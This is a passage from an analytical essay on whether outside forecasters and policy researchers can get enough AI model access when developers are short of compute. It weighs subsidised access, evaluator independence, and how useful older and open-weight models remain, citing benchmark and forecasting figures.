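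The billions of dollars that Nardo expects from philanthropists would probably cover the cost if developers charged no markup. A billion dollars a year is about 1.4% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes for compute over 12 months. But when chips are scarce, a price without a markup doesn't cover the value of the research the developer gives up. In the earlier example where research became twice as productive, a unit of compute rented at 0.71 was worth 1.12 in research. By that ratio, a developer that supplied $1 billion of compute at cost would give up research worth nearly $1.6 billion. It could afford this, but might want something in return.

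A developer might expect the recipients of access not to criticise it. In the comments on Nardo's post, a METR employee wrote that METR isn't very adversarial towards developers from day to day and has powers it doesn't use. The employee guessed that if METR lacked the access it needed to test an unreleased model, it would complain to the developer privately and wait until the model's release to say so in public. It would tell the government sooner, the employee thought, if the missing access meant it couldn't rule out an extreme danger.

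This caution is understandable, because a developer can end the access whenever it likes. Published criteria and fixed terms would help, as would having someone other than the developer choose the recipients. Under the EU's Code of Practice, evaluators are supposed to get versions of models with minimal safeguards. This is only a partial precedent, because it covers testing the models and not using them for a group's own research.

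Even a generous scheme would leave out most people. *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that access for selected partners loses most of the benefits of public release, because the public wouldn't find out for itself what the models can do.

### What older models can already do

Outside users could also keep using the last models developers released. Their short-term forecasts would suffer little at first, since Metaculus found almost no difference between two models released eight months apart. An older model that can search the news should be good enough to estimate the chance that a bill passes this year or that inflation exceeds 3%.

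There seems to be no comparable test of policy work, so the evidence is indirect. GLM-5.2 can stand in for an older model because it is about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was 1.5 percentage points behind Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions, but 38 points behind on translating software. An older model is therefore likely to do well enough at short tasks that an analyst can check, such as summarising consultation responses, sorting survey answers or explaining a study's methods. It is more likely to fail at a long report in which each step depends on the last.

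Mozilla says that on tasks shorter than about eight hours, either an open or a closed model "does the job". That is generous, because its figures are for the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and would be about seven hours for an open-weight model that trailed closed models by the lag Mozilla measured. The open-weight model would fail at half of all seven-hour tasks, so an analyst would have to check everything it produced at that length.

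An older model would not be much use for tasks that rely on recently developed abilities. The best score on Epoch AI's furniture assembly test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Someone who needs a model to interpret site photographs or engineering drawings would lose a great deal by switching to a year-old model.

Older closed models may not stay available either. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that Google has already removed Gemini 2.5 from its consumer developer API. Gemini 2.5 was Google's last generation to show the probability of each possible next token. Researchers may also be unable to repeat earlier results once a company retires the model they used. A developer short of chips has an extra reason to retire old models, since keeping one ready takes up chips even if few people use it.

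A downloaded open-weight model avoids this problem because, as AISI notes, its provider can't change or withdraw it. A forecaster could keep one for years and compare its predictions with what happened. But its built-in knowledge would stop at the date of its training data, so it would depend more and more on news searches.
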